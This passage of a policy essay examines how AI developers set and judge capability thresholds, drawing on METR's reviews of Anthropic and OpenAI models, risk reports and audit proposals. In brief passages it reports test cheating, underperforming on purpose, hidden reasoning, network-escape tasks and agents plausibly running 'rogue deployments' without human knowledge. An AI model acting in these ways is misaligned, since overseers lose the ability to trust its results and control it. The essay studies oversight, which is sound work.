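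The rule-out approach matters most when there is no usable measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A developer using this approach would have to treat a 40-hour threshold as crossed until it had better evidence.

This approach has precedents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision. The company could keep its existing safeguards if testing showed that a model was "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds. OpenAI took the same approach when it couldn't rule out the High cyber level for GPT-5.3-Codex and, later, the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows a version of the upper-bound rule for models that may be underperforming on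 purpose. If the company can't elicit a model's full ability, it can use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score if it tried.

A rule-out policy is only as strict as the evidence it accepts. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

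Anthropic followed up with five employees who had initially given less reassuring answers. It then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It recommends a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. METR based its own confidence partly on its tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research. In a separate review of sabotage risks, METR (2026) also gave weight to weeks of public deployment without major incidents. Neither period of use could have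 informed the decision to release the model.

### What false alarms cost

How cautious the rule should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *C* be the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary and *M* the cost of lacking them when they are needed. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

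If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches about 2%. This policy would be right even though about 49 out of 50 alarms at that probability would be false.

The damage a false alarm does depends on what the developer has promised to do. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching High in cybersecurity means adding safeguards, but reaching Critical means halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The same uncertain test result could therefore justify acting at High but not at Critical, unless the harm at Critical is correspondingly worse.

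In a reply reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how precaution put his company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei says the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, but gave many companies time to secure their systems. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many harmless requests, and competitors advertise that theirs are more permissive. Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to emphasise these disadvantages. The dangers may well have been real, so these aren't examples of false alarms, but a false alarm would put a developer at much the same disadvantage.

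Frequent false alarms may also tempt a developer to reduce its safety factors. The developer could limit this temptation by making its first response easy to carry out. At 4.9 hours, for example, it could start testing monthly, which would raise the alarm level to 7.2 hours. It could also add monitoring and commission an outside review, and save the most demanding measures for stronger evidence.

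### Task length, observed effects or specific tasks

The best argument for a threshold based on task length is that METR has measured time horizons for models going back to 2019, so a developer can estimate how soon a model might reach the threshold and prepare safeguards before it does.

But hours may stop being a good measure of difficulty on very long tasks. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can divide up a month-long project. Very long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records might be able to make progress on projects of any size. A developer with a threshold of 500 hours would then have much less warning than the past trend suggests.

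According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The essay also describes a colleague's proposal to measure the calendar time a large human team would need. That measure might rise more steadily, but it would be even harder to establish with human baselines.

A threshold based on observed effects, such as the speed of research, is closer to the harm. It can also be crossed by a large acceleration that falls short of full automation, a possibility METR says Anthropic overlooked in its argument about Opus 4.6.

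But these effects appear only once people are using the model, and it is hard to know how fast the work would have gone without it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR's November assessment was too uncertain to settle whether the pace of Anthropic's research had since more than doubled because of AI.

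According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed tracking progress during pretraining by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity before they turn the model into an agent, so it could give an earlier warning than research speed. But it is much less directly connected to any particular harm, because a small improvement in prediction doesn't show which new tasks the model can do.

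Specific dangerous tasks, such as breaking out of a realistic copy of the developer's own network, don't need to be converted into hours. Evaluators can set them before deployment and usually agree on whether the agent succeeded. However, these tasks cover only the routes to harm that someone has thought of, and an agent's first success may come too late to serve as a warning.

Partial progress can provide some of that warning. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it two software projects that it estimated would take a person more than 20 hours each. They failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, but one attempt got notably further than GPT-5 had on a program for planning when and where to stargaze.

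A developer can use all three kinds of threshold. Task length is best for deciding when to start preparing, and specific tasks should carry more weight in the decision to deploy. Observed effects can show whether that decision was wrong, and the developer can still reverse it if the first users are few enough.

### Getting stronger evidence

One proposal is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. METR's review of Anthropic's report shows how an outsider can check such an argument. For each major claim, METR rated the reasoning and supporting information separately from whether it agreed with the claim. Because METR assessed each claim separately, readers can see that it agreed Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research but was uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk from automated research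 low.

Developers and evaluators can also fix their assumptions before testing. METR chose its 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything about the actual delay. It was less careful in its earlier assessment of GPT-5, where it concluded that "incremental" further development was unlikely to be dangerous. METR had defined incremental development partly as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so the conclusion depended on assuming a limit on how much models would improve. It now intends to define such forecasts by calendar time or computing power.

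A permanent threshold would cause other problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, argues that any threshold in audit requirements must be open to change because the technology moves quickly. A developer can revise its rules between models, but not between seeing a model's results and deciding what to do with that model.

Evaluators also need long tasks that developers haven't seen. In November 2025, METR had very few tasks of more than 20 hours, and two of the five it gave as examples were entirely hypothetical. An outside organisation could build such tasks, keep them private and use each for only a few generations of models, so that a high score would be less likely to come from training on the answers.

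Even with good tasks, outside evaluators may have too little time and access. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told it on November 12 that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR also relied on OpenAI's word that training hadn't taught the model to hide its reasoning.

METR had better access in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI and designed the process to run periodically, regardless of release dates. This makes the process more useful for detecting danger before a public launch.

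METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own private information, and any of them could have left the study without the public being told. METR says that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgment. These concessions make the absence of a criticism weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise, though they don't invalidate METR's findings.

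On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring outside scrutiny. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, a regulator could ban a release, and independent experts would work inside each company with the same access as employees.

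Critics are wary of letting companies design their own oversight. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) said the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but didn't. A stronger rule would require an outside review whenever a model passes the alarm level and let the reviewer publish its conclusion without the developer's approval.
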